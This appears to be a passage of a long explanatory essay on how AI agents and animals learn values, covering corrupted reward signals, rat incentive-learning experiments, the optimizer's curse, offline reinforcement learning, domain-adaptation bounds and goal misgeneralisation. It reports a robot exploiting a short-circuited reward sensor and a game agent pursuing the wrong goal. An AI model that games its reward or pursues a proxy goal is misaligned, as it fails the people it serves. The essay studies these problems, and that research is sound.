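The proof that the strange explanations are simple depends on a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex. They see their result as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

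If the robot makes the modest assumption that people are usually better at getting what they want than at getting the opposite, it can dismiss the idea that the tenant secretly loves mess. But to tell whether the parents are considerate or tired, it would need to know more about parents. People constantly make such judgements about each other and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. A designer could give the robot similar assumptions, or it could learn them from human writing, but in both cases they would come from people.

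### When the reward signal itself is wrong

Suppose the designers plug the camera back in, but it sometimes gives the wrong reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked whether an agent could detect and correct such errors by itself. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

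An agent can't correct errors in its reward signal without some limit on what those errors can be. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues pair each possible world with a mirror image. If a state's true reward is 0.8, its true reward in the mirror world is 0.2, but the sensor there distorts it so that the agent receives the same signal. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If its true reward averages 0.8 in one, it averages 0.2 in the other. Any strategy's worst-case loss is therefore at least half that of the worst possible strategy. The robot may suspect that the shower reward is false, but for all it knows, the shower reward is real and the reward for baking a cake is false.

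As Everitt and colleagues say, this is unsurprising when the signal could be wrong in any way at all. Their next result is more worrying. They assume that only a few states give false rewards, that many states are good, and that the agent can go anywhere and stay there. Even then, an agent that treats the signal only as evidence about the true reward can lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step in the long run, when just two of 100 possibly faulty states are faulty. This is because an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. Nothing ever contradicts the shower sensor, for example, because it is the only source of information about the shower.

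The agent can partly protect itself by picking at random among the many states that seem good, because it will then usually avoid the few that are not. Under the same favourable assumptions, with at most 0.1% of states faulty, Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable version of this strategy loses no more than about 0.06 per step.

The agent can do better if it can also learn about each state's reward from other states. Suppose the robot can receive a score for the kitchen floor while standing in any of three rooms, and at most one room distorts the scores. Then at least two of the three scores are correct, and the robot can trust the majority. In general, if at most q states distort the signal, the agent can learn the true reward of every state it can check from more than 2q states, or from one state it knows to be reliable. Everitt and colleagues suggest that stories could provide such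 checks, because someone can describe a shower to a robot standing in the kitchen. A careful human evaluation in the laboratory could also provide them.

A majority vote can't correct an error that all the sources share. If the designers programmed the floor rule into every sensor, the robot would receive the same message in all three rooms, that the child's tower must be removed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot distinguish a world with no errors from one in which every source is wrong in a consistent way. They recommend combining different kinds of evidence, as people do when they learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

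## How animals and people learn what is good for them

Everitt and colleagues counted pleasure and pain among the ways people learn values, and neither needs a teacher. Others in the dispute have also cited human learners. Sutton showed a baby exploring her toys, Millidge pointed to children who know what they want before they can get it, and Byrnes thinks that people, like AlphaZero, develop complicated preferences from a fairly simple reward. Psychologists have studied how such learning works, often in rats and with everyday things like food, water and salt.

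Psychologists and biologists commonly assume that evolution has made some outcomes good or bad for an animal from the start. *On the origin of the reward function*, a review of the subject, calls food an innate reward and pain an innate punishment. But how good an outcome is also depends on the animal's condition. Water is more pleasant to someone who is thirsty, and warmth to someone who is cold. Experimenters can therefore create a distribution shift by changing only the animal's condition, for example by letting a hungry rat eat until it is full while keeping the cage, the lever and the food the same.

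### Rats that had to taste first

In the early 1990s, the psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson tested whether rats adjust to such a change immediately. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes a version of the test with 32 rats and two unfamiliar drinks, a lemon-flavoured carbohydrate solution and bitter sugar water.

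For six days, the rats alternated between being thirsty and having plenty of water. Each rat had three half-hour sessions with one of the drinks, half of the rats only on thirsty days and the other half only on days with plenty of water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink they had tasted. The researchers then let half of each group drink as much water as they liked, kept the rest thirsty, and gave every rat 30 minutes with the lever. The lever no longer delivered anything, so the rats could not find out during the test how much they now liked the drink.

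| Condition when first tasting the drink | Condition during the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |

The rats that had only tasted the drink while thirsty kept pressing the lever for it when they were no longer thirsty, at least as much as the rats that still were. The rats that had tasted the drink when they weren't thirsty cut back sharply, even though that tasting happened before they ever saw the lever.

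In a further experiment, 36 rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for the other. Each rat had tasted one drink while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they cut back on the action that had earned the drink they had tasted while not thirsty. They had separately learned which action brought which drink and how good that drink was without thirst, and they combined the two. Balleine and Dickinson call the second kind of learning *incentive learning*.

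The same holds when thirst increases. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained rats that had plenty of water and then made some of them thirsty. Only those that had already tasted the drink while thirsty pressed the lever more. Balleine (1992) found the same pattern with food, both when hungry rats became full and when full rats became hungry. The groups were small, with seven or eight rats each in the thirst experiments, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the studies agree.

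Rats don't always need the extra tasting. Steven Byrnes, in *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, describes a study in which thirsty rats worked harder for weak sugar water even though they had never drunk it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. If so, what they had learned about water carried over to a similar drink.

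The rats learned that a drink is worth less after they have had plenty of water, without any person rating their choices or telling them so. But they could learn this from three half-hour sessions with the drink only because their bodies already responded to it differently when they weren't thirsty.

### Rats that wanted salt before it tasted good

Laboratory rats get enough salt in their feed, so a serious lack of salt is new to them. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) used this to test whether an animal must experience something as good before wanting it.

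Twelve rats learned that when a metal lever came out of the wall with a particular sound, a tube would squirt water about three times as salty as the sea into their mouths. They hated the water and learned to turn away when the lever appeared, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. Another lever signalled a squirt of sugar water, which they liked, and a third signalled nothing.

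After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers gave the rats two drugs that produce the bodily signals of salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without delivering any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

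Later that day, the rats received the salty water again and mostly reacted with the tongue movements they normally made to sweet tastes. But they had already wanted the lever before they tasted the water again. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, they were much less attracted to the lever.

Temporal-difference learning cannot produce this change by itself. An agent that stored only a value for the lever would keep a negative value until a better experience corrected it. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats must have remembered the saltiness separately from how unpleasant it was. The lever reminded the rats of the taste, and something in the brain re-evaluated that taste according to the body's current needs.

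Robinson and Berridge use an existing mathematical model to describe the result. Leaving out later events, it says:

present value = learned value + log κ

The factor κ (kappa) represents the state of the brain and body. When the rat is in the same state as when it learned about the lever, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. Suppose the learned value is −2 and a lack of salt raises κ to 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the present value is about −2 + 3 = +1. The formula describes this reversal but doesn't explain why κ should rise for the salt lever and not for the lever that signals nothing. Dayan and Berridge's proposal explains the difference, since only the salt lever would bring saltiness to mind.

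Brain recordings also suggest that the evaluation depends on the body's condition. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons, brain cells that help to signal reward, became less active than usual when rats with normal salt levels tasted salty water. In rats short of salt, the same taste produced bursts of activity larger than those for sugar.

Byrnes also raises the possibility that the rats had occasionally been slightly short of salt earlier in life, found that their feed tasted better then, and generalised from that. He thinks this explanation is less likely than an innate response, but worth testing.

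### Why nearby rewards are different

Rats in one experiment had to taste a drink in their new condition before they changed their behaviour, while rats in the other wanted salt at once. A difference in procedure may explain this apparent conflict. In the salt study, the squirt of salt water had always come within seconds of the lever's appearance, whereas rats working for a drink had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and push open a flap before they could drink.

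Balleine had noticed in 1992 that rats that had never eaten the food when full kept pressing the lever for it, but often didn't open the flap to get it. Experiments by the psychologist Robert Rescorla seemed to count against incentive learning, because a single bout of illness after eating a food made rats work less for it, even though they had not tasted it again. But his apparatus had no flap, so the lever was one step closer to the food.

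Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, tested whether an action's distance from the reward explains the difference. Thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Immediately after their only session with sugar, half of the 16 rats received an injection that made them ill. The others received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the first group performed the later action less than the others did, but the earlier one just as often. In a second experiment, the researchers made all the rats ill straight after the sugar, and then let half of them taste it again. Tasting it again reduced the earlier action and had no further effect on the later one.

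Byrnes explains these results by distinguishing innate circuits from parts of the brain that learn. The innate circuits, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain rules such as "if salt is low, salt is good", but have very little information about what is coming. Other parts learn to predict particular events, such as a salty taste, and send these predictions to the innate circuits. In his account, such predictions fade quickly when an event is more than a few steps away. A learned value predictor, similar to a critic in reinforcement learning, can look much further ahead, but its estimates are based only on past outcomes.

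A story about Dickinson illustrates the difference. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit, and he gagged when he tasted it. After that, the low value he had learned for watermelon would have been enough to stop him from setting out.

The explanation fits both sets of results, but Byrnes offers it as a framework and does not try to prove it. If he is right, some changes in value take effect without new experience because the animal evolved to make them, and even these may not influence a longer plan until the animal has experienced the result. In both cases, the animal learns what leads to what, while an innate response determines whether the result counts as good.

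### People born unable to feel pain

A few people are born without one of these innate responses. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six children from three related families in northern Pakistan who had a genetic fault that stops pain signals but leaves the sense of touch, warmth, cold and pressure intact.

All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them in their first years, and some had lost part of their tongue. Most had also had fractures or bone infections that nobody noticed at the time. The researchers had first heard of a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals in street performances. He died after jumping off a roof, before they could examine him.

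These children could see blood and feel their teeth closing on something, but they did not learn in time to stop biting. Their injuries suggest that information about consequences is a poor substitute for pain, at least in early childhood. However, pain also makes us pull away by reflex, reveals injuries we cannot see, and makes us rest a broken leg. The children lacked all of these effects, so their injuries do not show how much the unpleasantness of pain alone contributes to learning.

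The people who could not feel pain learned something about it from others. The older ones knew which events ought to hurt, and some acted as if they were in pain after a football tackle. A child who cannot feel pain can learn to avoid hot stoves this way, but she then depends on feedback from people who can.

The surgeon Paul Brand tried to give leprosy patients a substitute for pain. Leprosy can destroy feeling in the hands and feet, which leads to severe injuries. *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (Brand and Yancey, 1993) describes how his team built gloves with pressure sensors that triggered a warning sound or light. Patients often ignored the warnings when they wanted to finish what they were doing. The team then replaced the sound and light with an electric shock to a part of the body that still had feeling. Some patients switched the device off before doing something that would trigger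 a shock, and switched it back on afterwards.

Brand's patients were intelligent adults who knew what the device was for. His experience came from clinical trial and error rather than a controlled study, but it suggests that an evaluative signal protects someone only if, like natural pain, it matters to them and they can't easily turn it off.

### Predicting one's own feelings

Unlike a rat, a person can try to imagine how a new situation would feel. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who have studied this ability for decades, conclude that people usually know whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant but tend to overestimate how strongly and how long it will affect them. They call this overestimation the *impact bias*.

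In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues asked junior academics to predict how happy they would be in the years after being granted or refused a permanent post. The academics expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years. But those the same university had refused in the previous five years were about as happy as those it had accepted. Gilbert and Wilson think we fail to foresee how readily we will find reasons to feel better about a disappointment. The comparison is imperfect because one group predicted its happiness and a different group reported it.

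Linda Levine and colleagues (2012) challenged the general finding in *Accuracy and Artifact*. They argued that researchers often ask people to predict their feelings in a way that makes them think about the event, but later ask how they feel in general. For example, a student might correctly predict that a bad grade will upset her, but be thinking about lunch when a researcher asks a week later how happy she is. When Levine and colleagues asked people specifically how they felt about an exam grade or an election, people's predictions turned out to be accurate on average.

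Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* that this criticism overlooked many studies that had avoided the problem. They also pointed out that the criticism concerned the strength of feelings more than their duration. The dispute leaves the size of the bias uncertain. But both sides mostly studied events such as exams, elections and career setbacks, which resemble things people have experienced or seen others experience. Accurate predictions about these events are weak evidence that people could predict their feelings in a life quite unlike their own.

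### Choices that change the person who makes them

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some predictions of this kind are impossible. In one of her examples, you have the chance to become a vampire. All your friends already have. They say it is wonderful, but that you can't understand what it's like until you become one. Her real-life example is having a first child.

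In a common account of rational choice, you imagine what each option would be like, judge how good that would be for you, and weigh that value by its probability. Paul objects that you can't do this if you can only learn what an experience is like by having it. The experience may also change what you care about, so you would judge the result by different standards from those you have now. Someone who loves travelling may not miss it once she has a child.

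Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that you can have good evidence of how much you would value an experience without knowing what it is like. Suppose a woman rates her present life at 3. She learns that, among people much like her who had a child, 70% rate their lives at 10 and 30% at −5. Her expected value for having a child is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, which is higher than 3, even though she cannot imagine what either outcome would be like.

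Research on prediction supports this reply in ordinary cases. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a particular man. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him than when they saw his photograph and profile. Most of them had expected the profile to be more useful.

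Paul answers that people who rely only on such figures set aside their own views of how they want to live. She suggests that we can instead choose an experience to discover what it is like and who we would become. The reports also come from people already changed by the experience. If every vampire recommends becoming one, this may show that vampire life is good, or only that vampires come to like it. The reply solves the problem of predicting how satisfied you will be, but it doesn't settle whether you should choose by your present or your future standards.

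The reply also relies on external feedback, since the woman learns about parenthood from other people's judgements.

### Learning for oneself and for someone else

Animals and people learn much of what is good for them without a teacher, which supports Sutton's picture of the exploring baby. But the rats could learn when a drink was worth working for because their thirst already affected how they responded to it, and the children who could not feel pain kept biting their tongues. Both findings support Byrnes's claim that learning from experience requires something innate.

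Innate evaluation normally helps animals and people, but it can also mislead them. Robinson and Berridge suggest that drugs can act on the same brain systems that made the salt lever attractive, so addicts may crave a drug even when they know taking it will be unpleasant. More experience with the drug may strengthen the craving.

This kind of learning also doesn't show a creature what is good for anyone else. The rats learned what salt and sugar were worth to them, but nothing in their training gave them a reason to care what the researchers wanted. Parents learn from experience what comforts their baby, but their distress at her crying is already there, an example of the innate social drives Byrnes describes. The designers of an agent meant to serve someone else would have to give it a substitute for these drives that responds to that person's good.

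## Whether learned values hold in situations the agent has not met

Suppose the household robot's designers did give it a good substitute for such drives. The camera rewarded the right things throughout the robot's year in the first flat, but it broke on the day of the move. The robot arrives in the new home with the values it learned and no way to get new rewards. Many of those values will still be right, such as the value of putting a jacket in the wardrobe. Others will be wrong, either because the robot never tried the action or because the new family wants something different.

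### Choosing the best-looking untried action

In the hall the robot finds a pushchair, a kind of object it has never seen, and considers five actions to take with it. None would put the pushchair where it belongs, so each has a true value of 0, but the robot's neural network still returns an estimate for each one.

| Untried action | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Put it in the bath | 0 | 1.2 |
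| Wheel it into the kitchen | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cover it with a blanket | 0 | −0.1 |
| Turn it upside down | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hang it on a coat hook | 0 | −0.9 |

The errors in the five estimates cancel, so the estimates average 0. But the robot chooses the action with the highest estimate, which is putting the pushchair in the bath.

An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one it has overestimated, even if it is just as likely to underestimate any given action. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse*. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for options that all have a true value of 0, with independent errors drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.56 with two options, 1.16 with five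 and 1.54 with ten. An agent that considers more options will therefore overrate its choice by more, on average.

The proof is short. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is really best. Then:

estimate(i) − true(i) ≥ estimate(i) − true(j) ≥ estimate(j) − true(j)

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than j, and the second holds because no option has a higher estimate than i. The last expression is the error for one fixed option, and the first is the error for the chosen option. If the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages 0, so the first averages at least 0.

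The effect is weaker when some options really are better than others. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced. When the true values are all the same, the agent overrates its choice by 0.85 on average. With a gap of 1 between neighbouring options, it overrates its choice by 0.54 on average and picks the best option 73% of the time. With a gap of 3, the average overestimate is only 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1, so the effect shrinks more slowly as the gap grows than Smith and Winkler first reported.

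Overrating a useless action does harm only if the robot could have done something better. Suppose it could put away a pair of shoes, a familiar action whose value it correctly estimates at 0.9. With five untried actions and standard normal errors, at least one estimate will exceed 0.9 about 64% of the time. In those cases the robot will leave the shoes on the floor and do something worthless with the pushchair.

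The error can also spread to familiar actions. In Q-learning, a common form of temporal-difference learning, the agent updates the value of an action using the highest estimate in the state that follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The robot has the correct estimate of the immediate reward for walking into the hall, which is 0. But it now estimates that an action available in the hall is worth 1.2, so with γ = 0.9 the update pulls the value of walking there towards 0 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. One step further back, the estimate is about 0.97, although the true value is still 0.

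van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that such errors can come from any source. If all the actions in a state are equally good and the errors average 0 across them, the highest estimate must still be too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where m is the number of actions and C is the average squared error. For five actions and C = 1, that is at least 0.5. When they tested a well-known Q-learning program on Atari video games, its estimates were consistently higher than the returns it actually got. In two games with extreme overestimates, its scores fell as the overestimates began.

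Their remedy is to choose the action with one set of estimates and look up its value in another. If the second set has independent errors, its estimate for putting the pushchair in the bath will average 0. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), the version that van Hasselt and colleagues built for neural networks only partly removes the bias. Two networks that learned from the same year in the same flat may also make the same mistakes about pushchairs, in which case the second can't correct the first.

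### What trying the action can correct

With a working camera, the robot would soon lower its estimate for the bath, because it would receive a reward of 0 where it expected 1.2. Overestimates can even be useful in this case, because they lead an agent to try unfamiliar actions and learn about them.

In replies to a critic of his essay on Silver and Sutton, Steven Byrnes argues that an agent that keeps learning usually corrects its own mistaken generalisations, because it does the thing that seemed good and the reward function then updates its values. He makes exceptions for actions the agent can't undo and states it deliberately avoids. For instance, an agent that wrongly expects a room to be unpleasant may never go in and find out.

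The robot can correct its estimate only if a reward arrives. With the camera broken, it can put the pushchair in the bath every morning and its estimate of that action's value will stay at 1.2. It could treat every missing reward as 0, but then it would also unlearn the value of putting jackets away.

The robot can do somewhat better if it has also learned a rule that predicts the reward from what it sees. It may have valued turning the pushchair upside down because it expected the pushchair to fold flat and fit in a cupboard. If the pushchair stays open on the floor instead, the rule predicts a reward of 0, and the robot can lower its estimate of the action's value. Experience has then corrected a false belief about pushchairs, as we would expect from Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. But if the rule itself is wrong, for example because it counts an object in the bath as stored, the robot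 will see the result it expected and will not correct its estimate.

### Learning from a fixed record

Engineers often want an agent to learn from a record of past experience, because experimenting on patients or with expensive machines would be dangerous or costly. The record contains rewards, but the agent cannot collect new ones, so this setting is a good test of how learned values fail once feedback stops.

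*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) tested whether learned values hold in situations the agent has not met, using a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. In one experiment, one agent practised while a second learned from the same data with the same algorithm. In another, the learner was given a million steps from an agent that had already mastered the task. In a third, the data came from an agent that added a lot of random variation to its movements, so the data covered many different actions.

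The learner did much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three experiments, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. In one experiment, the data came from an expert and showed only what happened after good actions. The learner gave some other actions unrealistically high values, switched to them, and never discovered the mistake. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar problem in Atari games, where existing methods trained on data from a single policy did worse than that policy.

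In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) looked for the cause with a design based on a 1963 experiment. In that experiment, two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled both animals' movements learned to see properly. Ostrovski and colleagues trained two learning programs on the same data in the same order, but only one, the active program, chose the moves.

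Across 57 Atari games, the passive program generally failed to learn to play well. On average, the two programs preferred different moves in more than 75% of game states. They mostly agreed about the value of the moves the active program usually made, but agreed less about other moves, which were rare in the data.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the passive program's poor play mostly to its neural network, which gives poor estimates for actions that are rare in the data. Errors spreading from one estimate to the next made the problem worse but were not its main cause. To test this, the researchers had the passive program learn from the active program's estimates of later states instead of its own. It then stopped overestimating relative to the active program, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games.

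In one experiment, researchers copied a skilled game-playing program, kept the original fixed, and went on training the copy on the original's games. Although the copy started out identical to the original, its play soon got much worse in most games. This suggests that a robot with a broken camera may do better to stop updating its values than to keep training on its old records. It would keep its existing mistakes but avoid adding new ones.

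The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive program's data came from its own games, and disappeared when half did. But the program was also given scores as rewards in those games, so the experiment doesn't show how much its own experience would help without them.

These failures can all occur in an unchanged environment. Wibowo and colleagues would class them as gaps in the data, which they distinguish from a change in the environment. A robot in a new home has both gaps in its data and a changed environment.

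### What pessimism gains and costs

An agent can avoid overrating actions by distrusting any estimate that little data supports. Fujimoto and colleagues' method does this by considering only actions similar to those in the record, and by giving more weight to the lower of the estimates from two value networks.

Suppose the networks estimate the value of putting the shoes away at 0.9 and 0.8. These estimates are close because both networks were trained on many examples with shoes. Their estimates for putting the pushchair in the bath are 1.2 and −0.4. If the lower estimate gets three-quarters of the weight, the shoes score 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.825 and the bath scores 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0, so the robot puts the shoes away.

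The method matched or beat the agent that collected the data in every task Fujimoto and colleagues tried. Its advantage was largest when the data were poor. In one task, the agent that collected the data acted at random 30% of the time and moved imprecisely the rest of the time, and the method did much better by picking out that agent's good actions. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that in an environment without randomness, a simplified version of the method does at least as well as the policy that produced the data, if it starts from a state in the data and the data have no gaps in their sequences of states.

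Pessimism makes an agent safer, but it also makes the agent miss good actions it has never tried. If the pushchair belonged under the stairs, putting it there might have a true value of 1. But if the networks valued that action at 1.6 and 0.2, its weighted score would be 0.55, and the robot would choose the shoes instead. With no new data, it would make the same choice every time. An agent that stays close to its record can combine the best parts of what it has seen, but it cannot discover better strategies outside that record, as Silver and Sutton most want agents to do.

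Pessimism also works only if the agent can identify which estimates are unreliable. The two networks disagreed about the bath, but they would probably agree about putting a dropped coin in the open dish, because the robot did this many times in the first flat and earned a reward each time. The child's presence makes this action dangerous, and neither network has learned that it changes the action's value.

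### A limit on how far a rule carries over

The coin is an example of a more general problem, which researchers in machine learning call *domain adaptation*. A system learns a rule in one setting, where someone has supplied the right answers, and then has to use it in another. Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave a well-known limit on its errors in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010):

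ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is the rule the system learned, which in the robot's case judges whether a situation is good or bad. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is how often the rule is wrong in the old setting, or source. ε_T(h) is how often it is wrong in the new setting, or target.

Two rules that the system could have learned may disagree more often in one setting than in the other. The divergence, d, is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate over all pairs of rules.

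The last term, λ, is the smallest joint error of any single rule available to the system. A rule's joint error is its error rate in the old setting plus its error rate in the new one. If some rule makes no errors in either setting, λ is 0.

To see why the limit holds, call that best single rule h\*. In the new setting, h's error rate is at most h\*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than in the old setting, where they could disagree only when at least one of them was wrong, which happened at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*) of the time. So h's error rate in the new setting is at most ε_S(h) + ½d + ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*), and the last two terms add up to λ.

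Suppose the robot could have learned either of two rules. Under the *floor rule*, a situation is good if the floor is empty. Under the *in-use rule*, it is also good if someone is using the things on the floor. In the first flat, both rules were always right, and the robot happened to learn the floor rule. In the new home, the child is playing with toys on the floor in 30% of situations. The parents are happy with this, so the floor rule is wrong and the in-use rule is right. In another 20%, the floor is empty and there is a coin in the open dish. These situations count as good under both rules.

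| | Parents don't mind the coin | Parents mind the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Floor rule's error in the first flat | 0 | 0 |
| Half the divergence | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| λ | 0 | 0.20 |
| Limit on the floor rule's error in the new home | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Its actual error there | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The robot sees the same toys and the same coin in both cases. It can calculate half the divergence without help by checking how often its two rules disagree, and it gets 0.30 in both. But λ depends on how often each rule conflicts with what the parents want in the new home. To measure λ, the robot needs the parents' verdicts, called *labels*, on at least a sample of situations there. More observation without labels would give it a better estimate of d but no certain information about λ.

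Giving the robot more rules to choose from doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose it could also learn a *safe rule*, which is like the in-use rule but counts small things within a toddler's reach as a problem. This rule is right in both homes, so λ falls to 0 even if the parents mind the coin. But the safe rule disagrees with the floor rule in 50% of situations in the new home, so half the divergence rises to 0.50 and the limit stays the same.

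People often assume that λ is small, and this is often reasonable. For example, two families in the same town probably agree about most things in a house. The limit is a worst case, and a rule can do much better than it allows. Still, the robot can't check by itself whether λ is small.

The formula counts every error equally, so leaving a coin in a toddler's reach counts no more than clearing away a tower too soon. It also treats the new setting as fixed, but an agent's actions help determine which situations it meets. A robot that approves of coins in the dish will put more of them there, and the 20% may become 40%. Ostrovski and colleagues make a similar point about their programs, whose own play creates the situations that test what they have learned.

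### A runner that missed the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) showed this kind of failure in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, and the program received a reward for reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the program still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

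*Goal misgeneralisation* means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an aim that matched the intended one only in training. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" both fitted the training data, because the agent had never trained on a level where the difference mattered. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded the agent for getting the coin wherever the coin was.

When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the program became less likely to miss it. This supports Byrnes's view that continued reward corrects such mistakes. But the correction came from rewards in levels where the two aims required different actions. Without any reward for reaching the coin, seeing it in unusual places would have done nothing to change the program's aim.

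### Carrying an intent to new objects

Some agents learn the reward itself from people, for example by training a reward model on human judgements. Such a model can keep producing scores after people stop giving feedback, but its scores are also estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies to them. If it scores ten equally good answers with independent standard normal errors, the highest score will be too high by 1.54 on average. On an unfamiliar subject where the errors are twice as large, the average excess will be about 3.08.

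A learned reward can also depend on the wrong features. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that watches someone pack a paintbrush and a sketchbook for an art class. The robot may learn that packing paintbrushes is good when the person wanted to pack art supplies. If it then finds modelling clay, its reward for packing the clay could be almost anything.

GIFT tries to solve this by having a language model put the person's aim into words. The model compares the person's demonstrations with other behaviour in the same scenes and writes down what seems to explain the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot meets new objects, the language model matches each one to a training object that served the same purpose, or marks it as irrelevant. The robot then scores a new plan ξ′ as if it were handling the old objects, using R(f(ξ′)), where f is the matching and R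 is the reward learned in training. It treats the clay as a paintbrush and packs it, without new training.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tasks with a simulated robot arm, using more than 50 objects in total. They measured how often each method correctly predicted which of two courses of action a person with a known aim would prefer. GIFT did best on every task, beating the next best method by 20% on packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and by 7% on keeping liquids away from electronics and sweeping paper away from a spill.

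A method that compared pictures of objects tended to confuse a broomstick with a paintbrush, and one that compared their names confused a toothbrush with a paintbrush. Both rated a paper ring as similar to a diamond ring when the aim was to store valuables. A language model that matched the objects without first working out the person's aim also did worse than GIFT. The robot therefore needed evidence of what the person was trying to do, as well as general knowledge about objects.

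These results support Millidge's claim that a model that has learned a lot from human writing can extend value judgements to new cases. But only the objects and their layout changed in the tests. The people wanted the same thing before and after, so the tests don't show what would happen if their aims changed too.

GIFT also depends on describing the aim at the right level of generality. A language model might infer from the same demonstrations that someone wants to pack painting supplies, and the robot would then leave the clay behind. Amin and colleagues report that the level can vary unpredictably, and their system can't yet detect its own uncertainty and hold back.

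They also prove that if each new state is very similar to the old one that replaces it, the score will be close to the one the learned reward would have given directly. But the proof relies on the language model to measure similarity, and it only compares the score with the learned reward. Like λ, it therefore doesn't guarantee that the score reflects what the person wants.

The coin example shows another limit of GIFT, which can match a new object only to an object from training or to nothing. A robot that learned its reward in a flat with no children never had to keep anything out of reach. Even if the language model can identify coins as dangerous to toddlers, it has no dangerous object from training to match the coin to. It could match the coin to a set of keys, which belong in the dish, or mark it as irrelevant, and both would be mistakes. The method works well for new objects that play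 roles seen in training, but an object with a new role requires a new reward.

### Everyday and distant outcomes

How well learned values apply to a new situation depends more on whether past rewards are informative about it than on how familiar it looks. Modelling clay looks nothing like a paintbrush, but packing it served an aim the robot had already learned. The coin in the dish looked the same as it had in the first flat, but its value had changed completely.

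Many new outcomes are close to ones that an agent's rewards already cover. One of Byrnes's examples is ice cream. People 100,000 years ago had never eaten it, but they would have liked it from the first mouthful because they innately liked sweet and fatty food. If an agent's reward still works, the agent can learn the value of such outcomes by trying them. If the reward has stopped, the agent has to rely on its existing estimates, which are likely to be fairly good for outcomes that resemble, in the ways that matter, the ones it has experienced.

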